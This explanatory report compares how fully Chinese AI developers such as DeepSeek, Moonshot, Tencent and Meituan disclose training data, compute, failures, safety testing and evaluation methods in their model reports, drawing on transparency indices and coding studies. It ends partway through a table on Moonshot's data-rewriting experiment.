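# What Chinese technology giants and AI startups disclose in their model reports

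## Who publishes model reports in China, and what is in them?

Chinese companies develop some of the most widely used AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they let anyone download many of them. Downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion worldwide by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). On Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, they made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year. Anyone who downloads a model can run and test it, but the files do not show what text the developer trained it on, how much the training cost or what went wrong during training. Outsiders depend on the developer to disclose these details.

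Developers differ widely in how much they write. DeepSeek described its V4 models in a paper of more than 50 pages. Tencent released its Hy4 model in November 2026 with a document on safety testing but, as far as press coverage shows, no general account of how it built the model.

### The nine companies

Six of the nine companies compared here are large companies whose main income comes from businesses other than AI models. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and publishes video games; its Hy team, formerly called Hunyuan, develops the Hy models. Baidu runs a search engine and develops the ERNIE models. ByteDance is the company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok, and its Seed team develops the Seed models. Ant Group operates the payment service Alipay and develops the general-purpose Ling models and the Ring reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.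 Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and electric cars, and develops the MiMo models. Meituan delivers food and other goods, and develops the LongCat models.

The other three are startups whose main business is AI models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, develops the Kimi models under its founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops models that generate text, video and speech.

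Both technology giants and AI startups in China have published full model reports. In 2025, Baidu published one on ERNIE 4.5, Ant on Ling 2.0, Meituan on LongCat-Flash, Xiaomi on MiMo-7B, and MiniMax on M1.

### How a developer builds a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has 120,832 tokens in Tencent's Hy4 preview. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that good continuations become more probable.

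Before training, the developer chooses an architecture, meaning the layout of the network. Most of the recent large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, networks that contain many parallel blocks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. The model card for Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes a typical layout. Of the network's 78 layers, 77 each hold 256 experts plus one shared expert that processes every token. A routing component picks eight of the 256 for each token. The model has 770 billion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active, meaning used for a single token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

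Pre-training comes next and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Its error on a token, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. It normally falls during training. A sudden rise is called a loss spike, and a bad one can force the developer to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion pre-training tokens for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters (13 billion active). Some pre-training text may be synthetic data, which another model wrote.

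Developers who disclose how much computing they used usually give it in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. When a company gives neither, outsiders can still estimate the FLOPs of pre-training from the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, which makes the token count one of the more informative figures in a report.

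Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek then combined the specialists by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In DeepSeek's version, the new model writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. DeepSeek distilled from its own models, but a developer can also distil from a competitor's.

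Finally, the developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A self-reported score is one the developer measured itself. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions during the test. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can inflate the score because the model may have memorized them. To find out whether a design choice helped, a developer needs a controlled comparison of two training runs that differ in that choice but have the same model size, data and token count.

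### Technical reports, cards, posts and papers

In a technical report, a developer describes how it built a model and how the model scored. The developer decides what to include, and coverage can be uneven, as the contents page of *DeepSeek-V4* shows. The chapter on infrastructure, the software and engineering behind the training, takes up about nine pages. The subsection on constructing the pre-training data, which covers 33 trillion tokens, takes up at most one page, since it and the next subsection both start on page 24. The report also includes a subsection on mitigating training instability and a closing discussion of limitations.

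Reports can also change after publication, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from. Moonshot posted *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on an earlier model, in July 2025, and a second version is dated 3 February 2026.

A model card is shorter and usually sits on the download page. Tencent's card for Hy4 preview lists the network's dimensions in detail and includes instructions for running the model. It also names two known faults: the model reasons for longer than necessary on complex tasks and checks its own work too much. Tencent writes that it scaled up the training data and built some of it around the work of its own engineers, game developers and analysts, but it gives no token count. Hugging Face links two papers to the model, neither of them about Hy4 itself. One covers IndexCache, an efficiency technique. The other is DeepSeek's report on V3.2, linked because Tencent, one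 of the largest companies in the group, based its attention design partly on that startup's design.

Some developers publish a separate safety card, often called a "system card". Tencent published one for Hy4. According to *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), it covers the safety evaluation methods, the test results and the known risks. Such a card is useful, but it doesn't replace an account of how the model was trained.

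The launch post, the announcement on the company's own website, appears first and reaches the most readers. Its main purpose is to present the product. Moonshot AI's post *Kimi K3* has a table of 35 benchmark results with notes on how Moonshot obtained them, a short list of limitations and a description of the architecture. For more detail on the training, it refers readers to a forthcoming technical report. Moonshot also claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into capability. Xinhua misreported this as an increase of 250 percent, which would make K3 3.5 times as efficient, so press accounts are worth checking against the developer's own documents.

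None of these documents has to pass outside review. Peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a paper to independent experts who can demand changes before publication, is rare for large language models, partly because it takes months and a flagship model may be replaced within a few. DeepSeek has put at least one paper through peer review. Its paper on the reasoning model R1, first released in January 2025, appeared in *Nature* that September. Reviewers can ask for missing details and challenge weak claims, but they do not normally retrain a model of this size to check the results.

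### Open weights are not the same as disclosure

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters. Chinese companies and media often call such models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that the term mainly refers to open weights for AI models, whereas in traditional software it means that the source code is public. A closer equivalent to open-source software would also include the model's training data and code, but developers rarely release all of these.

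Moonshot released a lot of material with Kimi K3. On 27 July 2026 it published the weights of all 2.78 trillion parameters, of which the model uses about 104 billion per token. On the same day it released a 47-page technical report and two pieces of its infrastructure software, having released a third in April. In its Chinese announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot says the report covers the architecture, the image-processing component and the post-training, and includes experiments in which it removed or changed individual parts, as well as results on nearly 20 internal test sets.

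Some of the figures are very exact. Moonshot counted 51,219,741 sandboxes during training and evaluation. These are isolated temporary computers in which a model can edit files and run programs, and Moonshot built them from 1,505,678 different software images. A sandbox could sit idle for up to 98% of its lifetime between the model's instructions, so Moonshot's system paused it to free memory and could resume it in as little as 49 milliseconds. These figures come from *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026), a Chinese business article about the release.

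Moonshot did not publish the total number of training tokens for Kimi K3. It also left out the GPU-hours and the number and type of chips used for the main pre-training run, as *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, notes. The training data, the reward models that scored K3's answers and the complete training pipeline are not all public either, according to 许. Outsiders can download and inspect K3, but they cannot work out from Moonshot's figures how much computing power its pre-training took. A rough estimate is possible for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because DeepSeek gives the token count.

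A separate licence governs what people may do with a model's weights. Tencent released Hy4 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 consecutive months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". K3's licence is more restrictive than Hy4's, although Moonshot has disclosed more than Tencent about how it trained its model.

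### Which flagships have a full report?

Companies release models faster than they publish reports, so the newest report often describes an older model than the one on sale. The table lists the newest flagship and report for Tencent and Moonshot as of December 2026, and for DeepSeek as of the V4 preview. It leaves out the newest flagships and reports of Baidu, ByteDance, Ant, Xiaomi, Meituan and MiniMax because they are unconfirmed as of December 2026.

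| Company | Flagship | Newest full technical report | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 (4 November 2026) | None reported for Hy4; safety card only (20 November 2026) | Yes, since 20 November 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October 2026) | Kimi K3 (27 July 2026) | Yes, since early November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, preview version (2026) | DeepSeek-V4, on the preview versions (2026) | Yes |

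Tencent released Hy4 in stages, starting with the weights of Hy4 preview on 28 August 2026. When it launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised weights and system cards within days, and it released both on 20 November. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that Hy4 is the same size as the preview and that Tencent says it is better at following instructions, at research and at long texts and tasks. The download includes the base model, so researchers can study Hy4 as it was before post-training, which many developers do not allow. Neither TechNode nor Phoenix mentions a technical report, though Tencent has written full reports in the past, for instance on Hunyuan-Large in 2024.

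Moonshot's gap is smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially larger post-training compute". The July report on K3 therefore still applies to the architecture and the original pre-training, but it does not cover the additional post-training that produced the new model's gains. The computer scientist Andreas Maier wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report, and that most of it listed benchmark gains. The weights were not yet available, so nobody outside Moonshot could check those gains. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. No full report on K3.1 Pro appears to have followed.

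DeepSeek's report describes the model its customers use, though both the report and the model are previews. If DeepSeek trains a later V4 model further, the published token counts and training steps may no longer fully describe what customers use.

A company can also publish a report or open weights for a different model from the ones it sells. In August 2025 ByteDance released Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters and open weights, but it did not release the weights of the main Seed models that it sells through its cloud service. Readers may learn little about those commercial models from Seed-OSS.

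## How can disclosure be measured?

Two research projects have counted what AI developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's flagship model, which can be answered from anything the company has made public. In a November 2026 study, Bahaeddin Türkoğlu of Ankara University examined the code of language models and a sample of technical reports. He used the reports to record what developers disclose and whether they tested the design choices they present as new. Of the nine companies, the Index covers only DeepSeek, while Türkoğlu's sample includes reports from five.

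### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of such models on transparency since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on one flagship model each. A company earns one point for each of 100 questions, or "indicators", that it answers well enough. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and what rules they must follow.

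Each indicator has a written standard, and some are strict. To earn the point for languages, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1% of its text, give the shares to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages. Alibaba named 119 languages and dialects for its Qwen 3 models but gave no shares, so it got no point. The Index has no half marks, so Alibaba scored the same for languages as for the water used in training, about which it disclosed nothing.

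Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could reply, which raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average.

Companies that prepare their own reports have an advantage, because they can add facts they have never published. The team approached 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. Baidu declined to take part. DeepSeek and Alibaba submitted nothing, so the team compiled their reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent and a Chinese-speaking author. Both companies may have scored lower as a result.

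*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, against an average of about 41. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the other eight, but three of them, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, finished in the bottom half.

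DeepSeek's total score doesn't reflect how much it discloses about building a model. It earned 11 of the 34 points for resources, compared with an average of 9.2 and Alibaba's 6. DeepSeek fell behind on the indicators about use after release, earning no points for usage data, impact or monitoring. The table lists the points for data, compute and safety, taken from Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and *Alibaba Transparency Report*.

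| Indicators | DeepSeek-R1 | Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Data (20) | 5: sources of synthetic data, its purpose, processing methods, their purpose, data size | 3: sources of synthetic data, its purpose, data size |
| Compute (9) | 4: training time, number and type of chips, who provided them, how DeepSeek divided the computing time | 1: who provided the chips |
| Risks (5) | 1: list of risks considered | 0 |
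| Measures against risks (5) | 1: list of measures | 0 |

Some points are harder to earn than others. Alibaba got its only compute point because a company web page says that Alibaba Cloud develops Qwen. DeepSeek published the number and type of its chips and the GPU-hours for each stage of training, but it got no point for the amount of compute because that indicator requires a figure in a unit such as FLOPs. Stanford CRFM noted that outsiders could estimate the FLOPs from the published hours. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned the point for the amount of compute.

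DeepSeek's list of risks includes false statements, privacy, copyright and bias. DeepSeek wrote that it used reinforcement learning to make R1's answers less harmful, but the scorers credited it with no measured results on any of these risks at release. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmark questions, though Alibaba had done so for an earlier model, Qwen 2.

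Peer review seems to have helped DeepSeek's score. The scorers used the supplement to its *Nature* paper to work out which models generated R1's synthetic data and how many GPU-hours the reasoning training took. They cite no comparable document for Qwen 3.

None of the six large companies is in the Index. Alibaba can serve as a stand-in, since it too earns most of its money from other businesses, mainly online shopping and cloud computing. The startup disclosed more about resources than Alibaba did, contrary to the expectation that large companies publish more. But this comparison covers only one pair of models from the first half of 2025, and Alibaba's habits may differ from those of Tencent or Meituan.

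There appears to be no newer edition as of December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) has since been published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but it covers the same edition. The AI Safety Index covers only safety practices and grades companies rather than reports.

### Did developers test what they call new?

A technical report usually presents some parts of the model as new and implies that they made it better. A higher score for the whole model is weak evidence for this, because the gain could also come from more data, cleaner data or a longer training run. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, in one shared implementation and found that most did not help.

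Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models with open weights. He counted something as a novelty claim if the developer called it new in the abstract, the introduction or the list of contributions. He then sorted the claims about architecture and training by the evidence for them:

- a controlled comparison, with and without the new part
- a comparison in which other things changed as well
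- no comparison

Twelve of the 40 reports made no such claim. The other 28 made 73 claims. They gave a controlled comparison for 19 (26%), a comparison that also changed other things for 20 (27%), and no comparison for 34 (47%). Only four reports gave controlled comparisons for all of their claims.

Türkoğlu also recorded what the reports disclose about training. Twenty-nine gave the number of pre-training tokens and 12 gave the compute. Only two described the data mixture (the sources and their proportions) well enough for someone else to rebuild it. One report, on the model OLMoE, provided all three.

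Six of the 40 reports come from the companies compared here. All six give a token count but only partly describe the data mixture.

| Report | Compute given? | Novelty claims | Controlled comparison | Other things changed too | No comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | Yes | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Youtu (Tencent) | No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
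| MiniMax-01 | No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Meituan's report on LongCat-Flash shows why one overall grade for openness would mislead. In this group, only the LongCat-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reports disclose both the number of training tokens and the amount of compute. But Meituan made nine novelty claims, a third of all those in the 2025 reports, and ran no controlled comparison for any of them. It offered uncontrolled comparisons for six, while DeepSeek offered no comparison for the three novelty claims in its V4 report.

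Together, the two large companies controlled 1 of 12 claims and the startups 4 of 11. I wouldn't read much into that gap. Nine of the 12 claims come from LongCat-Flash, and without it the large companies' rate is one in three, about the same as the startups'. The number of claims to test also depends on how a developer writes, since two teams could build the same model and one could describe nine features as new while the other describes only two.

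For V3, DeepSeek disclosed the compute it used and backed two of its three claims with controlled comparisons. It did neither for V4, which came out about a year and a half later. A company's grade on one report may therefore be a poor guide to its grade on the next.

Not all six reports describe flagship models. Youtu comes from a Tencent laboratory separate from the Hy team. Moonshot wrote the Kimi Linear report to present a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, so a controlled comparison was close to the paper's purpose.

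### How reliable are Türkoğlu's counts?

Türkoğlu drew his sample from one software library, Hugging Face's transformers, as it stood on 13 November 2026. Of the library's 171 language-model architectures, 80 linked to no paper and so could not enter the sample. These are the least documented, so the overall figures probably overstate how much the industry discloses. The sample contains no report from Baidu, ByteDance, Ant or Xiaomi.

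AI models did the coding, and no human has checked it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report and supplied a verbatim quotation for every value. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotations appear in the reports, but it could not check whether the models had understood them. Claude and GPT often differed on what counts as a novelty claim. Both listed 51 of the claims, and only one of them listed the other 53. Grok settled 7 of the 19 cases of controlled comparison, so some of the small numbers in the table could easily be off by one.

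To show how well the coders agreed, Türkoğlu used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each coder used each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For the data mixture, the coders agreed on 30 of the 40 reports, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. Kappa was only 0.30, which puts *p*ₑ at about 0.64. The coders therefore did only a little better than chance, which would have produced agreement on roughly 26 reports. Chance agreement was this high mainly because the coders marked "partial" so often.

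They agreed much more on facts that are easy to look up, with a kappa of 0.88 for compute and 0.81 for the token count. Kappa was 0.67 for the type of comparison behind a claim, counting only the claims on both lists. The compute marks in the table are therefore fairly reliable, the numbers of controlled comparisons are less reliable, and the "partial" marks for data are the least reliable.

Even a correct mark depends on how the item is defined. Türkoğlu marks compute as disclosed in the DeepSeek-V3 report. The Index used the same report to score R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, but gave no point for the amount of compute. The marks differ because Türkoğlu's coders accepted GPU-hours as disclosure of compute and the Index did not.

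### Three levels for five fields

Comparing the nine companies requires a scale coarser than 100 indicators but finer than yes or no, so the rest of this report uses three levels: nothing, partial, and enough to check. "Enough to check" means that an outsider could test the developer's statement by calculation or by repeating the work. It does not mean that anyone has done so or that the statement is true.

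| Field | Nothing | Partial | Enough to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No amount and no sources | A token count, or broad types of source | Token count, named sources and their shares, so that others could assemble a similar mixture |
| Compute | No FLOPs, GPU-hours or chips | Some of these, or figures for only part of the training | FLOPs or GPU-hours for the final training run, with the chips and the stages covered |
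| Failures | No problems mentioned | A problem named, or a general statement about stability, without measurements | What went wrong, how badly, and what the developer did about it |
| Safety | No risks, safeguards or tests | Risks or safeguards listed without results, or results without a method | Named tests, with results and enough of the method to repeat them |
| Evaluation method | Scores only | Some settings, or settings for some benchmarks | Prompts, settings and harness for the main benchmarks, and the origin of competitors' scores |

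Each grade applies to one model, not to a company, and is based on the developer's own documents about that model. The length of those documents does not count toward the grade. Moonshot's long report on Kimi K3 lacks a total token count, while Tencent's short model card for Hy4 preview earns "partial" on failures because it names two faults, overlong reasoning and too much self-checking. To reach the top level, Tencent would have to show how often these faults occur or how many extra tokens they use.

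This report does not add the five grades into a total, because a sum would let a full account of compute offset missing safety information, and few readers want both for the same reason. Controlled comparisons have no separate field because they concern what a developer tested rather than what it disclosed, and a company that never ran one could still publish everything it knows.

### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

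DeepSeek published its V3 report in December 2024. Stanford CRFM quotes long passages from it because R1 is built on V3, and those passages are enough to try out the scale.

V3 gets "partial" on data because DeepSeek discloses some details, but not enough for anyone to rebuild the mixture. DeepSeek gives the amount, 14.8 trillion tokens. It also says that the text covers more languages and has a higher share of mathematics and programming than for its previous model, V2, but it doesn't give the shares. The later *Nature* supplement lists web pages and e-books as the sources.

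V3's compute disclosure is rated "enough to check". DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours, exactly the total it states for pre-training. With 2,048 chips, each trillion tokens would take about 3.7 days and all of pre-training about 55 days, which fits DeepSeek's "less than two months". Extending the amount of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

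All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so the calculations show only that the numbers are consistent with one another. Still, a false total would have to fit the chip count, the token count and the training time. The numbers also leave out earlier experiments, for which the Index found no figure.

The grade for failures is "partial". DeepSeek calls the pre-training "remarkably stable" and says it had no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and never had to return to an earlier saved copy. This is more than many developers disclose, and it is specific enough that it could be proved false. But the training may have had smaller spikes that were recoverable, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many there were or how large.

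The DeepSeek-V3 report scores "nothing" on safety. It describes post-training to align the model with human preferences, but that is a general aim, not a safeguard against any particular risk. Stanford CRFM credited DeepSeek with a list of risks when it scored R1 from the company's documents, but that list comes from documents later than the V3 report.

The evaluation method gets "partial". DeepSeek ran the competing models itself under the same setup, according to Türkoğlu, so readers at least know where those scores came from. The report does not state how many training runs its results are based on. For R1, released the following month, the Index found neither the code nor the full prompts that outsiders would need to repeat DeepSeek's tests.

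## What do the reports say about training data?

DeepSeek's report on V4 gets the same "partial" grade for data as its report on V3. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents as categories, but gives no share for any of them. It also describes what DeepSeek changed since V3. DeepSeek filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk, collected more multilingual text, and favoured scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents. It also added "agentic" data, meaning examples of a model carrying out tasks with tools.

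Other developers similarly disclose a total token count, a list of broad categories and sometimes the share of one category. The table includes figures from Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). For Tencent, ByteDance, Ant and MiniMax, it gives only headline figures from the developers' own release documents. A dash marks an unconfirmed item. The table omits Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 because its token count is unconfirmed.

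| Company | Model | Pre-training tokens | Shares disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large (2024) | 7 trillion | Nearly 1.5 trillion tokens synthetic |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS (2025) | 12 trillion | – |
| Ant | Ling-1T (2025) | More than 20 trillion | Reasoning text above 40% in the later stages |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash (2025) | About 20 trillion in the main stage | Science and code 70% in the second phase |
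| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | 30 trillion | 27 trillion text only, 3 trillion in a stage with images and sound |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | None |
| MiniMax | M1 (2025) | 7.5 trillion, on top of an earlier model's training | Science, code, books and reasoning 70% |

Most of the training-data shares that the reports disclose are for science, code or reasoning, the abilities that developers advertise. Ant, for example, presents "reasoning-oriented data" as one of the innovations of Ling 2.0 in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). Meituan, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Moonshot do not break down the text by language in their data sections, so readers cannot tell how much of it was Chinese.

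The large companies disclose slightly more than the startups about what share of their training data each type makes up. Tencent, Ant, Meituan and Xiaomi each give at least one share, and MiniMax is the only startup that does. A single share provides limited information, however. Meituan's 70% applies only to its second phase, and readers can't calculate the share of all training data because Meituan does not disclose how long that phase lasted.

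The developers give short, similar lists of their data sources. Xiaomi's text came from public web pages, books, academic papers, code, and science and engineering material. Moonshot divides Kimi K2's text into web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge", categories that mix source with subject matter. None of the four developers whose data sections are compared here names the websites or book collections it used.

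### What a token count includes

A report's headline token count can mislead readers who use it to compare models or estimate compute. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. But Moonshot built K2.5 on Kimi K2, which was already trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, bringing the total to about 30 trillion. Moonshot then used several hundred billion more to train the model to handle long texts and videos.

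Xiaomi splits its token totals by training stage. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash processed 48 trillion tokens, against 30 trillion for the much larger Pro. Flash processed slightly fewer tokens than Pro in the text-only stage (26 trillion against 27 trillion), but far more in the stage that included images, video and sound (22 trillion against 3 trillion).

Even Xiaomi's totals leave out two later parts of training. One is "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the model trained on examples of agents at work. Xiaomi gives no token count for it. The other is reinforcement learning, where each update used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, most of which the model generated while attempting tasks. A thousand updates would use about 3 trillion tokens, a tenth of Pro's pre-training total.

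Moonshot AI published training data totals for K2 and K2.5 but not for K3, its largest model. In K3's launch post, the company attributed part of the model's efficiency gain to "refined training and data recipes". It did not say what it had refined, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the data.

### Older reports hold part of the description

Developers often describe their data by referring to an earlier report. Moonshot writes that "most" of K2's data processing followed the methods of Kimi K1.5. DeepSeek "largely" kept V3's processing for V4. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi writes that its processing largely followed that of MiMo-7B, with more weight on text in which distant passages depend on each other.

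This saves repetition, but readers can't tell what the exceptions are when a report uses words such as "most" and "largely". Xiaomi listed synthetic data among its sources in *MiMo* (2025), the report on MiMo-7B, but not in its source lists for MiMo-V2-Flash and MiMo-V2.6. It may have stopped using synthetic text in pre-training, or may have counted it under another heading, such as code.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how much disclosure carries over from one release to the next. They applied 24 pre-training indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index to 41 entries, each a model or a group of related models, from 17 families. They counted an earlier report towards a later model only if the developer had stated that the information still applied. Their sample includes only one of the nine companies covered here, DeepSeek.

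DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points for each of its first three entries, up to V2, to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. The lower scores mean that the documents for the newer models met fewer of the requirements, not that DeepSeek withdrew anything. Across all model families, scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases and rose in six.

DeepSeek leads Alibaba on resources in the 2025 Index, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 tie at 5 on Islam and Zaman's narrower set of indicators, which leaves out post-training. DeepSeek's lead therefore depends on which parts of the training one counts.

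An AI model drafted these scores, and both researchers checked every one. The second researcher saw the first's decisions, so the study gives no independent measure of how reliable the scores are.

Of the 27 open-weight entries in the sample, 23 met the standard for data size, two met it for languages and none met it for subjects, so the gaps in the Chinese reports are typical. Developers can disclose more, as Meta did in 2023 when it named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the sampling proportion of each. Its reports on later Llama models contain no equivalent list.

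### How Meituan prepared the data for LongCat-Flash

Among the large companies' reports compared here, Meituan's has the fullest account of a data method. The main stage of pre-training, on about 20 trillion tokens, involved four steps:

1. **Extraction.** Meituan used a modified version of trafilatura, an open-source tool that separates the main text of a web page from its menus and adverts. It processed scientific material separately to preserve formulas, code and tables.
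2. **Filtering.** A classifier removed clearly poor documents. A finer screening then judged the rest on qualities such as fluency and completeness.
3. **Deduplication.** Meituan removed near-copies with a method called MinHash and handled repetitive web templates separately.
4. **Mixing.** Meituan decided how often the model would see each kind of document.

MinHash makes the third step affordable. Comparing every pair of documents in a huge collection word by word would take far too long. The method instead treats each document as a set of short word sequences and applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number that looks random. It keeps only the smallest number. For two documents with sets *A* and *B*, the probability that their smallest numbers match is

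|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the share of all their sequences that both documents contain. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short fingerprint, and the fraction of matching entries in two fingerprints estimates how much the documents overlap. Meituan does not disclose how much overlap it treated as a duplicate.

Meituan mixed its training data in two phases. In the first, it scored each document for quality and for how much variety it added, and used the scores to set how often the document would appear. It then reduced advertising, sports and job listings and increased science. In the second phase, it raised the combined share of science and code to 70%. It added code gradually because preliminary experiments, for which it gives no figures, had shown that a sudden cut in general text made the model temporarily worse. As it did so, it monitored perplexity,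 a measure of how poorly the model predicts text it has not trained on.

The next stage trained the model on reasoning and coding, partly with synthetic data. Meituan linked concepts in a graph and created problems by combining concepts from different parts of it. It then made the problems harder over several rounds and checked the solutions both in words and by computation. The size of this stage is unclear. Meituan writes of "trillions of data" in the overview, but describes a final dataset of hundreds of billions of tokens in the section on this stage. It may have trained the model on the dataset several times, or it may be counting something else in the overview.

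Meituan reports using another 100 billion tokens for long texts, split into two steps of 80 billion and 20 billion. The material included books, novels and whole software projects.

Meituan also describes how it checked its training data for contamination from test sets. It removed any web page or code document that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test set. It checked synthetic data and question-and-answer pairs with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It discarded any document whose similarity to a test question was above 0.9, or between 0.7 and 0.9 if the wording also overlapped.

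These thresholds are specific enough for others to reuse. But the 13-token rule misses reworded or translated test questions, and the similarity check did not cover ordinary web pages, where such questions can appear. Meituan does not list all the test sets or say how many documents it removed, so the effect on its scores is unclear.

### How Moonshot rewrote text for Kimi K2

Among the startups' reports compared here, Moonshot's gives the fullest account of training data, though it covers only one part of the data. High-quality text is scarce, and a model trained too many times on the same documents may memorize their wording instead of learning from them. *Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot used a language model to rewrite documents so that K2 would be trained on the same facts in different words.

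Moonshot prompted the rewriting model to use different styles and points of view. It split long documents into pieces (256 tokens each in its diagram) because a model asked to rewrite a long document in one go may shorten it and lose information. The model rewrote the pieces in order, with earlier text as context, and Moonshot joined the results. It then compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with the original. For mathematics, Moonshot instead turned documents into something like a student's study notes and translated material from other languages into English.

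Moonshot tested the idea on an early version of K2, using text from a wiki. It compared three ways of giving the model ten passes' worth of that text and measured the results with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, read ten times | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, read ten times | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions, each read once | 28.94% |

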